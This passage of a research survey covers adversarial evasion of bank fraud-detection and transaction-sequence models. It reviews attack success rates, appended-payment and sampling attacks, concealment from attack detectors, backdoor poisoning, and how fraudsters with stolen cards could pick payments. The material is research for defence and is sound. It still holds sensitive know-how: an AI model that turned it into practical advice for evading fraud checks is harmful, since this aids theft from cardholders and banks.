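| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 89% | 88% | 100% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80% | 76% | 84% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54% | 45% | 64% | 100% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 95% | 94% | not tested | 100% |

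The active-learning detector combines anomaly scores with a random forest trained on investigators' feedback. The researchers left Banksealer on the settings the bank's analysts had chosen and tuned the other detectors.

Comparing the evasion rates with the first column gives a rough idea of how much the attack achieved. Logistic regression already missed more than half of ordinary frauds, and Banksealer missed nearly nine in ten, so their high evasion rates are not very informative. The random forest's rate is more informative, because it missed fewer than 4% of ordinary frauds but accepted 63% of the transfers in the black-box attack. The ordinary frauds followed different patterns, so the surrogate may not account for the whole gap.

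The abstract gives a range of 60% to 100%, but six values in the full results are below 60%, including the active-learning detector's 54% and 45% in the table above. The paper's discussion attributes the 45% to the random forest, apparently by mistake.

More knowledge made little difference until the attacker had the complete detector. Access to the bank's training data even lowered the evasion rate against the random forest, from 63% to 57%. The white-box rate was 100% by design, because the attacker made only the transfers that had passed an exact copy of the detector. This meant making fewer transfers. Against the random forest, 39.3% of the planned transfers passed the copy, compared with 58.5% that passed the black-box surrogate.

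An attack with a high evasion rate can still be detected. In the black-box attack, the random forest caught at least one transfer from 93% of the targeted customers. Carminati and colleagues warn that this would make the method risky for a real criminal.

The sums stolen are also lower than the evasion rates suggest. If 63% of the roughly 936 transfers the attacker submitted had succeeded at €2,500 each, the loss would have been about €1.47 million, but the reported loss was €650,507. One possible reason is that the simulation stops an attack on a customer once the detector catches a transfer.

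In the third scenario, the attacker planned five transfers of €15,000 from each account. The evasion rate against the random forest was almost the same, at 62%, but the loss rose to about €8.1 million. The evasion rate against the active-learning detector rose from 54% to 84%. Larger transfers were therefore not consistently easier to catch.

### An insider who can write the features

An employee with enough access might be able to insert a finished feature vector into the bank's system without having to find transactions that produce it. Carminati and colleagues tested this case in an appendix to the 2020 study. They ran three standard attacks on a neural network, allowing the attacks to change aggregated features directly, and then gave the altered vectors to a random forest that stood in for the bank's detector. Both models used the same training data and features.

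| Attack | Fooled the neural network | Also fooled the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient attack | 99.3% | 16.1% |
| JSMA | 98.2% | 16.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack | 12% | 9.3% |

JSMA repeatedly changes the feature with the most influence on the output. JSMA and the simple gradient attack both fooled the neural network almost every time, but few of their examples transferred. The attacks also needed large changes to the original frauds. The 12% for Carlini and Wagner's attack is surprisingly low for a strong white-box method, so its settings may have been unsuitable.

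Attackers therefore face another obstacle besides the inverse problem. Even an insider who didn't have to produce real payments would have got at most 16.1% of these examples past the random forest. The method that starts with real transfers got 63% past a random forest in the main experiment, although the two tests used different data and features.

A likely reason is that large, unconstrained changes produce rows unlike anything in the training data, and two models may treat such rows very differently. Transfers combined with real histories stay closer to the training data. Similarity between the surrogate and the target doesn't seem to explain the higher rate, since the random-forest surrogate worked even better against the bank's neural network, at 85%.

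### Training on attacks that start from the payment

A defender can also alter the raw transaction, update the features that depend on it, and train the detector on the result. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, take this approach in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*.

Some features can be recalculated exactly when a payment changes. If a card's payments in the last hour add up to €1,200, including a current payment of €100, lowering that payment to €50 lowers the sum to €1,150. It is much harder to start from a desired feature value and find payments that produce it. To raise a card's daily count from 5 to 12, an attacker would have to find seven other payments and move them into the same day, which would change every other feature computed from those payments.

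When an attack changes the time of a payment, updating its features exactly can require a new search through the transaction history. This would be too slow to repeat throughout training, so Melo and colleagues estimate some features instead. For a busy shop's monthly total, they look up the average value in the new hour, assuming that one payment makes little difference to the total. For a single card, where one payment can matter a lot, they train a separate model to predict how the features change with the delay. They remove the features they can't predict well, which doesn't significantly reduce the detector's accuracy.

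Melo and colleagues limit the attacker by giving each change to the raw payment a penalty from 0 to 100. Disguising the network connection has a penalty of 3, changing the amount has a penalty of up to 26, and switching to a completely different card has a penalty of 49. They drew on interviews with fraud experts to set the penalties, but describe the exact values as illustrative. Applying penalties to the raw payment avoids penalizing the attacker several times for one action, since a new amount can change dozens of aggregated features.

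The data came from a payment network and included about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The detector was a set of gradient-boosted trees, and the attacks used its scores to search through possible changes. Even random search succeeded about 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the budget. The most effective changes involved a new card, which resets the card's history. A greedy search, which makes the best available change at each step, did better than random search at nearly every budget.

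Melo and colleagues trained detectors adversarially by repeatedly attacking 5% of the frauds in the training set and adding more trees. They measured how well the detectors caught frauds while flagging at most 1% of genuine payments. Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented a drop of about 30% in this measure. Under the strongest attacks, the ordinary detector did no better than random guessing, while the adversarially trained ones still worked. Without an attack, the adversarially trained detectors scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary one.

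Training against the most powerful attacker did not always produce the best detector. A detector trained against an attacker with a budget of 30, too small to cover a new card, resisted cheap attacks better than detectors trained against attackers with larger budgets.

The tests used the same kinds of changes as the training, so they don't show how well the detectors would handle a new type of fraud. Melo and colleagues also compare their detectors only with one that had no adversarial training. Changing aggregated features directly during training might also work, as training on invalid records did for most of Simonetto and colleagues' loan models. This would remove the need to update the features from the raw payment.

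## Models that read the whole transaction sequence

Sequence models take a client's transactions in order, rather than the bank's totals and averages, and learn how to summarise them. For the card with payments of €20, €30 and €40, the input is three items, and a new payment of €150 adds a fourth. This removes most of the inverse feature-mapping problem, because an attacker who wants a particular item at the end of the sequence only has to make that payment.

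The design of these models comes from language processing. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, called its embedding. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, do the same with bank records, using merchant category codes as the main tokens. They attack two types of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM, which read the embeddings one by one and update a summary after each one, and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for patterns in short runs of neighbouring tokens.

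### How payments differ from words

Text attacks seem a better starting point than image attacks because they already handle discrete tokens. But they usually allow a change to any word, and an attacker can't rewrite payments the bank has already recorded. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, point out that someone who wants a better credit score can't remove a past purchase and can only make another one. The new payment therefore usually goes at the end of the sequence.

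Payments also depend on their neighbours much less than words do. A pharmacy purchase can follow almost anything, so an inserted payment is harder to recognise from its context than an inserted word. A payment is more complicated than a word because it has a category, an amount and a time. The 2020 study joined several fields into one label, such as 4814_1030_3 for category 4814, transaction type 1030 and the fourth-lowest of ten amount bands. The 2021 study kept separate embeddings for categories and amounts, and sorted the amounts into 100 bands.

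With text, researchers can check whether a change preserves the meaning, as swapping "film" for "movie" does. There is no accepted way to check this for payments, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a pharmacy purchase to resemble a bookstore purchase. Fursov and colleagues instead count how many transactions are inserted, deleted or replaced, so adding a €5,000 purchase counts as the same size of change as adding a €5 one.

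### A gradient step between tokens

FGSM can't add 0.03 to a merchant category, but it can change the category's embedding. The 2021 version picks a random token $x_i$, takes a gradient step from its embedding $e(x_i)$, and replaces the token with the one whose embedding is closest to the result:

$$\tilde{e} = e(x_i) + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{e(x_i)} L\right) \qquad\quad x_i' = \arg\min_{v} \|e(v) - \tilde{e}\|_2$$

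Suppose groceries have the embedding (0.2, 0.1) and pharmacies (0.3, 0.3), and the gradient is positive in both directions. A step of 0.05 gives (0.25, 0.15), which is still closest to groceries, so the category stays the same. A step of 0.1 gives (0.3, 0.2), which is closer to pharmacies, so the attack changes the category to pharmacies. Unlike one-hot columns, learned embeddings can place some categories close together, so a modest step can be enough to move from one real category to another.

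The closest token may be far from where the gradient step ended. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*, warn that converting back to real tokens can move the sequence so far that the gradient is no longer useful.

### Appending and sampling

Concat FGSM, the attack in the 2021 study, follows the rule against changing past transactions by adding random transactions to the end of the sequence and running FGSM only on those. It can add them one at a time or all at once. In the main experiments it adds four, or six for the dataset with the longest sequences.

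FGSM selects purchases without checking whether the client would plausibly make them. A variant called LM FGSM accepts only tokens that are likely enough in context according to a language model trained on transaction sequences.

Sampling Fool, from the 2020 paper on language-model attacks, doesn't use a gradient at all. It hides random tokens in the sequence, has a language model propose replacements, and repeats this to produce a hundred or more candidate sequences. It then keeps the candidate that most reduces a surrogate's confidence in the right answer. If $p_j$ is the language model's raw score for token j, the attack draws that token with probability

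$$q_j = \frac{\exp(p_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(p_k/\tau)}$$

Raising the temperature τ makes the sampling propose less likely tokens more often. If two possible tokens score 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 88% at τ = 1 and 73% at τ = 2, the value used in the 2021 study. Concat SF uses the same sampling to choose tokens to add to the end of the sequence, and a sequential version picks the most damaging token at each step.

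Earlier evidence suggested that an attacker limited to additions could do well. The 2020 study of embedded sequences tested an attack that could only add tokens, though at any position. It lowered a classifier's accuracy by 62 percentage points, as much as an attack that could also replace and swap tokens, but it needed more edits. The argument for adding without removing came from banking, but the test used news text.

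### What a few added payments achieved

Fursov and colleagues used four datasets from financial institutions:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Clients | Average sequence length | Accuracy of the target GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | which of four age groups | 29,973 | 86.0 | 56.2% |
| Age 2 | which of four age groups | 6,886 | 42.5 | 66.3% |
| Client leaving | whether the client leaves the bank | 5,000 | 48.4 | 67.2% |
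| Scoring | whether the client defaults on a loan | 332,216 | 268.0 | 86.2% |

(The Scoring figures don't fit together, because the reported total of 3.1 million transactions would give each client fewer than ten.)

The target and surrogate were both GRUs, the target trained on 65% of each dataset and the surrogate on the rest. The next table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same after a black-box attack, with the average number of edits in brackets.

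| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, by sampling | 45% (12.9) | 29% (5.2) | 69% (14.8) | 78% (5.7) |
| Replace, by FGSM | 49% (1.8) | 21% (3.5) | 47% (8.7) | 67% (8.4) |
| Append, by sampling | 49% (2) | 25% (2) | 62% (2) | 73% (6) |
| Append, by sequential sampling | 45% (2) | 12% (2) | 55% (2) | not reported |
| Append, by FGSM | 47% (4) | 19% (4) | 46% (4) | 44% (6) |

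Restricting the attack to the end of the sequence did not weaken it much. On the loan data, appending six transactions changed more predictions than replacing an average of eight.

The study claims that an average of no more than two edits can fool a model with a probability of at least 0.8. The only black-box result that supports this is for sequential sampling on Age 2, where 12% of predictions stayed the same. The study also reports a score that divides each success by its number of edits. With exactly two edits each time, the score should be half the share of changed predictions, or 0.44, but the table gives 0.39, which would mean that 22% of predictions stayed the same. All the other two-edit results agree with the formula, so the 12% may be a misprint. Without it, the black-box table doesn't support the claim.

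The description of the main measure is also misleading. The text calls it the rate of correct classifications after the attack, but the formula counts how often the model repeats its original answer, right or wrong. Some results are higher than the model's accuracy, which fits the formula better. The measure therefore treats changing an already wrong answer as a success for the attack, and about a third of the model's original answers on Age 2 were wrong.

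Sequential sampling changed most of the Age 2 predictions but reduced the model's confidence in its original answer by an average of only 0.09, so many of those predictions must have been close calls. The loan model's results are harder to explain this way, because six appended transactions changed 56% of its predictions and lowered its confidence by 0.22 on average.

An attacker who had the target model's parameters did much better. Appending transactions with FGSM changed 100% of predictions on Age 1, 95% on Age 2, 65% on Client leaving and 86% on Scoring. In further tests on the Client leaving data, longer histories were harder to attack and required more added transactions.

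The added payments can also be small. On Age 1, with one appended transaction, an amount limit of 300 left 9% of predictions unchanged, and a limit of 100,000 left 4%. Limits in between left 1% to 20% unchanged, with no steady trend. Fursov and colleagues conclude that the model learns mostly from the category. One appended transaction worked better in this test than four did in the black-box table, perhaps because this test used the target model's own gradient.

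In all four tasks, the model labels a client from their whole transaction history rather than detecting fraud. The natural attacker is the client, who can make a few extra purchases before applying for a loan. A fraud detector has to decide about each payment as it arrives, so a harmless purchase added after a fraudulent one comes too late to affect that decision, and one made before it also has to get past the detector. The results therefore apply more directly to credit scoring than to detecting stolen-card fraud.

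The 2020 studies included a fraud task, but it used medical insurance claims. In the language-model study, the sampling attack hardly affected the fraud classifier. It scored 0.01 out of a maximum of 1 on the measure that divides successes by edits. Only 1.5% of the patients in that dataset were frauds, so the average is a poor guide to how often a fraudulent claim would get through.

### A surrogate of a different kind

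A fraudster doesn't usually know which type of network a bank uses. The 2021 study tested several combinations, and the table below shows the share of predictions that stayed the same when FGSM appended transactions.

| Target | Surrogate | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | GRU | 47% | 19% | 46% | 44% |
| LSTM | CNN | 30% | 80% | 43% | 64% |
| CNN | GRU | 2% | not reported | 53% | 50% |

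On Age 2, this attack was almost useless when it used a CNN to attack an LSTM. Three of the other four attacks also left about 80% of predictions unchanged, while LM FGSM left 38% unchanged. Fursov and colleagues report that attacks work much worse when the model used to build them differs from the target, but on Age 1 and Client leaving, the mismatched attack on the LSTM worked slightly or considerably better than the matched attack on the GRU.

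They suggest that appended tokens work well against recurrent networks because these networks give more weight to the end of a sequence, whereas a CNN treats all positions alike. This doesn't explain why the strongest result in the table is against a CNN. Whether an attack transfers seems to depend on the dataset at least as much as on the architecture, and a bank can't rely on an unusual architecture for protection.

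### Plausible payments and detectors

Since there is no good measure of similar meaning, researchers use a language model to judge whether an altered sequence is plausible. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$PP(x) = P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)^{-1/n}$$

A lower perplexity means that the language model gives the whole sequence a higher probability, so the history is more ordinary. On Age 1, sequences altered by Sampling Fool had a perplexity of 4.28, compared with 17.76 for those with transactions appended by FGSM. FGSM kept adding the same few categories, and only 11% of its additions were of a kind already in the client's history, compared with 80% for Sampling Fool.

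Fursov and colleagues then trained a second GRU to tell real sequences from altered ones. Half the test sequences were altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, by sampling | 50.0% | 62.3% | 66.1% | 42.2% |
| Replace, by FGSM | 49.3% | 94.6% | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| Append, by sampling | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
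| Append, by FGSM | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 100% |

The detector recognised appended transactions almost perfectly, even when a language model had proposed them, so low perplexity evidently doesn't guarantee that an attack is hard to detect. One likely reason is that appended transactions are always in the last few positions, which makes them easier to find. The detector did little better than guessing against replacements made by sampling, but an attacker can't make those replacements because they would change past transactions.

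The detector would be less useful in a real bank than these percentages suggest. If one client in a thousand attacks the model, a detector that correctly classifies 98.6% of attackers and 98.6% of other clients raises about 14 false alarms for every attack it catches. Its training data also included examples of the same attacks used to test it.

Adversarial training also worked against most of the attacks. On Age 2, about 15,000 adversarial examples were enough to make the model robust to each attack except Sampling Fool. Fursov and colleagues had found the same difference on bank transactions in the 2020 language-model study, using a model that predicts clients' gender. Retraining cut the score of HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose the best token swap, from 0.97 to 0.10, but Sampling Fool's score only fell from 0.72 to 0.71. Gradient attacks tend to reuse a few powerful tokens, which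 a model can learn to discount, while sampling spreads its changes over many ordinary ones.

### Attackers and defenders in competition

In these studies, the same researchers designed the attacks and the defences. Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an attack-defense game*, instead organised a competition in which different teams attacked and defended the model. The model predicted loan defaults from at least 300 transactions per client, and 4% of clients had defaulted. Attackers could change up to ten transactions per client and had to keep each amount within the normal range for its category.

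The organisers scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen client who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and below that the model more often gives the higher risk score to the client who repaid. The original GRU scored about 0.69. The best team, with full access to the model, lowered its score to about 0.25, and the organisers estimate that a leaked model could be broken completely in about two weeks.

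The top ten attackers and top ten defenders then competed without seeing each other's models, and ROC AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that a truly effective attack needs access to the model. Their results support this conclusion rather than their claim in the same paper that the models are vulnerable even to black-box attacks.

Most of the strong attacks used repeated search. In the standard version, the attacker generates 1,000 possible substitutions, keeps the one that most damages a surrogate's score, and does this ten times. The winning attack was a variation on Sampling Fool that kept 100 promising candidates at each step and often scored them with an ensemble of 100 boosted-tree models.

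The organisers later tested the leading methods against each other. The table gives the ROC AUC of four models when an attacker can make ten changes.

| Model under attack | No attack | Random changes | Search guided by the basic GRU | Search guided by boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic GRU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| GRU averaged over nine samples | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Boosted trees | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
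| Boosted ensemble with filter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

An attack seriously damaged the performance of the GRU or the boosted trees only when it was guided by that same model. Otherwise it was hardly more effective than random changes. The ensemble in the last row first removes transactions that a separate classifier flags as suspicious. The organisers trained this filter on a selection of attacks, so it may work less well against new ones.

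The averaged GRU makes nine predictions, each from a random 90% of the client's transactions. Each prediction would omit only about one of the ten altered transactions, which seems too few to explain the model's resistance to the attack. Zaytsev and colleagues also found that shuffling the transactions did not make the predictions worse and that averaging over shuffled versions improved them. If the attack on the basic GRU depended on where the altered transactions were placed, shuffling would weaken it.

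A bank may also not need a sequence model for such a task. The boosted trees used 400 aggregated features, mostly sums and averages by merchant category, and predicted defaults better than the GRU did. Those features also gave some protection, because methods for searching trees directly assume that an attacker can change each input separately, which is not the case with these aggregates. But order may matter more for fraud. *FraudTransformer* (Aminian, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a transformer on tens of millions of banking transactions and other events, and found that it detected payment fraud better than XGBoost and better than versions of the same model without information about time or position.

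The competition made attacks easier by letting the ten changes replace past transactions. A simple baseline that appended ten transactions from another client left the ROC AUC at about 0.69. The scoring also rewarded attacks for making reliable borrowers look risky, which no borrower would want. However, ten changes in 300 transactions is a tight limit, and on a second dataset, about clients leaving a bank, three changes reduced a GRU's score from 0.77 to 0.37.

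Attackers with access to the training process pose a different threat from the one the competition tested. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that one to three chosen tokens were usually enough to trigger a hidden response in a transaction model, but only after the attacker had tampered with it.

### Timing and concealment

The studies so far count edits and pay little attention to when a payment happens. Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, explain why the norms used for images don't work for timed events. They compare two sequences by

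$$\text{Dist} = \sum_i \left( \left|(t_i' - t_1') - (t_i - t_1)\right| + \rho \,\mathbb{1}[c_i' \ne c_i] \right)$$

where t is an event's time, c is its category, and ρ sets how much a changed category counts. Take a grocery payment at 10:00, a pharmacy payment at 10:05 and a fuel payment at 11:00. Delaying only the groceries by six minutes puts the pharmacy first. The distance is then nine minutes plus two changed categories. Delaying all three payments by six hours gives a distance of zero.

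One attack first chooses a new order for the events, then adjusts their times without disturbing that order. It significantly worsened a transformer's predictions of the next event on four real-world datasets. But the distance between the original and altered sequences is a poor guide for fraud, since a bank may treat three payments at four in the morning very differently from the same three at ten. An attacker also can't reorder past payments and can only choose when to make new ones. *ROBAD*, a 2025 paper on detecting malicious users from their posts, notes that standard adversarial training is hard to apply for a similar reason, because attackers write the next post instead of editing earlier ones.

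Other researchers have tried to hide the changes from a detector. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, add a second term to an iterative version of FGSM:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \left[L(f(x^t), y) - \alpha \log D(x^t)\right]\right)$$

D is a detector's estimate of the probability that someone has altered the sequence, and α sets how much the attack tries to lower D. Sokerin and colleagues measure concealment as 1 minus the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Adding the new term raised concealment from 0.239 to 0.878, while a similar measure of damage to the target model fell only from 0.861 to 0.744.

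The experiments don't show whether an attack like this would evade the detectors that easily caught appended transactions. They used six series of continuous measurements, such as power consumption, where an attack can change every value slightly. The concealment score also appears to come from the same detector the attack was trying to fool, so another detector might do better. The method also worked poorly with SimBA, an attack that needs no gradient, which makes it less useful to a fraudster who doesn't have the bank's model.

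### Pretrained transaction models

Financial companies now train much larger sequence models on unlabelled transactions and then adapt them to several tasks. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) describe a family of such models at the digital bank Revolut, which learn by filling in hidden parts of banking events. *CADENCE* (2026) reports that PRAGMA was trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users, has up to a billion parameters, and is used for tasks including fraud detection and credit scoring. Visa's TREASURE was trained on six billion card transactions to predict a cardholder's next one. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) explains that other models learn by comparing different parts of a client's history. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) notes that several payment companies report using pretrained models in production.

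As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an evasion attack on any of these pretrained transaction models, and the results for small GRUs and CNNs may not apply to them. A model trained on billions of events might be better at detecting an odd purchase, but it could also have weaknesses that carry over to every task built on it. The recent benchmark by Zeng and colleagues does not settle the question, because it tests models that take a single table row as input.

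Some developers have already borrowed a defence from image research. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) trains a pretrained fraud model on inputs altered by signed gradient steps, as in FGSM, so that its scores stay stable when amounts, times or payment descriptions change. Stable scores under these alterations don't show how the model would respond to a few real payments chosen to evade it.

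The nearest test of that kind, *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026), uses a general-purpose language model to read a person's Amazon purchase history and judge whether the person knows a type of product well, for instance before writing reviews. The system fetches the history directly from the source, so a cheat can't edit it and has to make real purchases within a budget. Even a simple attack with a modest budget shifted the model's score noticeably, and Breckenridge and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on what a stronger attack could do. A fraudster with a stolen card would have a harder task than the shopper in this test, who can add purchases without a fraud detector blocking the card.

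## Few attempts, late feedback and decisions that cannot be undone

HopSkipJump can use 1,000 queries to alter a single image. A fraudster's queries are payments with stolen cards. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018) reports that fraud ended within five transactions on 84% of the compromised accounts in a large financial institution's data. At five queries per card, 1,000 queries would use up 200 cards to get one payment accepted. The attack would then have to start again for the next payment, because it explores the decision boundary only around one input.

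### What a fraudster can learn from an attempt

Stolen cards cost money, so a fraudster has to learn from few attempts. In their 2023 survey, Lunghi and colleagues explain why the fraudster also learns less from each attempt than an attacker learns from one query to an image classifier.

Image-classifier attacks do not carry over to transaction data partly because a fraudster may get the final verdict late. An image attacker gets an immediate answer about one known input. But suppose a bank accepts three payments on Monday and an investigator blocks the card on Wednesday. The fraudster can't tell which payment looked suspicious, or whether the cardholder reported the card stolen.

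The fraudster also can't see some of the features, such as the number of recent frauds at a payment terminal. If a detector refuses payments above €200 at terminals with recent fraud and above €400 elsewhere, it might accept €300 at one shop and refuse €250 at another. These results would be contradictory for HopSkipJump's binary search, which assumes only the amount has changed. A fraudster who doesn't know a card's history has the same problem with the features computed from it.

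Finally, the bank keeps updating the model to follow concept drift. Research on image attacks usually assumes that an attacker can send queries fast enough for such changes not to matter. Lunghi and colleagues argue that this fails for payments, since automatic checks block cards that are used too often. (Drift might help a different kind of attacker. If recent payments have a large influence on retraining, poisoning the model takes fewer of them.)

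These limits affect the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Suppose a fraudster has one type of payment that the bank accepts 60% of the time, and a second, untested type whose acceptance rate is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The fraudster can exploit the first type, or explore by trying the second once and switching to it permanently if the bank accepts that payment. The trial raises the expected acceptance rate of later payments to 71%, provided the fraudster learns the result before making them. The table gives the expected number of accepted payments.

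| Situation | Use the known type throughout | Try the new type first |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ten attempts, immediate verdict | 6.00 | 6.89 |
| Ten attempts, verdict after five more attempts | 6.00 | 6.34 |
| The same, but the bank changes its model before the verdict arrives | 6.00 | 5.90 |

The last row assumes that a model update makes the trial's result useless but leaves the known type at 60%. Late feedback removes more than half of the gain from exploring, and the update removes the rest.

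All of these problems shrink as a fraudster gets more cards. Lunghi and colleagues point out that someone with unlimited cards could use each one only once while studying the detector, so it wouldn't matter if the cards were later blocked. Such an attacker could also finish before the model changed. The survey leaves open how many cards a fraudster would need to become a serious threat.

### Choosing which opportunities to use

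*Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who sees n inputs arrive one at a time and can attack only k of them. The attacker must decide whether to attack each input as it arrives and can't go back to it later. If the attacker can see how promising each input is, this is the k-secretary problem, in which an employer interviews n candidates in random order and must hire or reject each on the spot.

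Suppose an attacker can use only one of three opportunities, whose success rates are 90%, 50% and 20%. The attacker learns each rate only when that opportunity arrives. A simple rule is to skip the first opportunity and take the next one that has a higher success rate, or the last one if none does.

| Order of arrival | Opportunity used |
|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 20% | 20% |
| 90%, 20%, 50% | 50% |
| 50%, 90%, 20% | 90% |
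| 50%, 20%, 90% | 90% |
| 20%, 90%, 50% | 90% |
| 20%, 50%, 90% | 50% |

The average success rate is 65%, compared with 53% for a random choice and 90% for an attacker who knows the whole list in advance. The competitive ratio is a rule's expected result divided by the result under perfect foresight, which here is 0.65/0.90, or 0.72. For long streams and a single attack, the best ratio any rule can guarantee is 1/e, or about 0.37.

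With more than one attack, the rule needs a list of the best values so far. Suppose k is 2, and the attacker sees opportunities with 30% and 50% chances of success during the watching period. The next three are 40%, 90% and 60%. Mladenovic and colleagues' algorithm, VIRTUAL+, attacks whenever a new value beats the lowest on the list, which it then replaces. It attacks at 40% and 90%, for an expected 1.3 successes. The older algorithm, VIRTUAL, skips the 90% opportunity because the value it would replace came from an attack, not from the watching period. It attacks at 40% and 60% instead, for an expected 1.0 successes. Perfect foresight would give 1.5. For long streams, VIRTUAL+ guarantees a ratio of at least 0.427 with two attacks and 0.477 with four.

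An attacker without access to the target model has to estimate these values on a surrogate. If an input among the true best k also ranks among the surrogate's best k with probability at least γ, the guarantee is still at least γ times its original value. With γ at 0.8 and two attacks, the guarantee is at least 0.34.

Choosing which images to attack made a large difference in the image experiments. Against an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, FGSM examples built on a surrogate succeeded only 2.1% of the time on randomly chosen images. When VIRTUAL+ selected the images, 68.2% of attacks succeeded if the attacker was allowed ten, and 12.7% if allowed 1,000. A small budget doesn't protect a model if the attacker can wait for easy cases. But the selection depends on a good surrogate. When the attacker used PGD against ordinary MNIST classifiers with 1,000 attacks, VIRTUAL+ succeeded 49.7%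 of the time and random selection 67.9%. Mladenovic and colleagues found that many of the PGD examples that looked strongest on the surrogate failed on the target.

The model's limit on attacks fits payments because it reflects how each attack raises the chance of detection. But the attacker in the model intercepts other people's data and can watch without penalty. A fraudster creates the payments and would have to score possible ones on a surrogate model before submitting the best, as Carminati and colleagues' simulated attackers did. In the model, the attacker can also continue after a failure, and an attack never changes the value of later opportunities, but neither is true of a single stolen card.

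### Acting before the rest of the data arrive

An attacker may also have to change part of an input before seeing the rest. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, write the perturbation at time t as

$$r_t = g(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-d-1})$$

where d is the delay in processing the data and g can use only what has already arrived. An attacker who waits longer knows more about the input but has less of it left to change. Stolen-card fraud has a similar structure, because the fraudster can't alter past payments and doesn't know what the cardholder will buy next.

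Their method is imitation learning. They first run an ordinary attack, called the expert, on each complete example to compute where to put the perturbation. They then train a recurrent network to predict the expert's output from the part of the example that has arrived so far.

Gong and colleagues tested the real-time attack on a system that recognises ten spoken commands. The attacker could add five 0.01-second bursts of noise to each one-second recording. The attack succeeded up to 43.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best expert. Most of the gap apparently came from the network's failure to copy the expert, rather than from having to act early. Its bursts were off by an average of 0.1135 seconds, and its predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds after it had heard the whole recording.

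The expert also made about 750 calls to the target model for each recording, trying 10 candidates in each of 75 rounds. The training set had more than 20,000 recordings, which brings the total to about 15 million calls. A fraudster would have to make those calls to a surrogate, and all of the surrogate's mistakes would carry over to the attack.

### A stolen card as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning does not need the expert. A program, called the agent, tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. In El-Awady (2021), *Adaptive Stress Testing for Adversarial Learning in a Financial Environment*, the agent plays a potential fraudster against a simplified card-fraud detector that combines a linear regression classifier with business rules.

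Adaptive stress testing comes from safety research, where Kochenderfer and colleagues describe it as a way to find the most likely path to failure in a simulated system, such as one that prevents aircraft collisions. In El-Awady's case, a failure is a successful fraud. The paths the agent finds show the classifier's limits, and the bank can add rules to block them. In their survey, Lunghi and colleagues describe the same work as maximising the revenue from a set of stolen cards. These aims can conflict, because the most likely successful fraud may be a small purchase that earns little.

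Mead and colleagues had already built a small model in which one payment affects the next. The agent chooses the size of each payment based on how many small and large payments it has made on the card. Getting a card costs $50, an accepted small payment earns $5 and an accepted large one earns $50. The card stops working at the first refusal, or after five payments. The detector, a logistic regression, uses the same two counts and the size of the new payment.

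After each card, the agent updates its estimate Q of what an action a is worth in a situation s:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{N(s,a)}\left[G - Q(s,a)\right]$$

G is the total earned from that point on, and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that situation. Against a fixed detector, the agent found the best strategy fairly quickly within 200 simulated cards. When Mead and colleagues changed the detector's threshold at regular intervals, the agent captured a smaller share of the possible profit. Changing the threshold more often than every 16 cards gave the defender no further benefit.

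Some of this protection may come from the way the agent learns. The update gives old and new results equal weight, so after 100 trials of an action, the next result moves the estimate only about 1% of the way toward that result. An agent that gave recent results more weight would adapt faster. The detector was also weak, with a ROC AUC of 0.64, and lowering the threshold makes it refuse more genuine payments. *RESONANT* proposes a more selective version of this defence, in which the bank uses reinforcement learning to decide when to switch to a different classifier.

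### Learning from accepted payments

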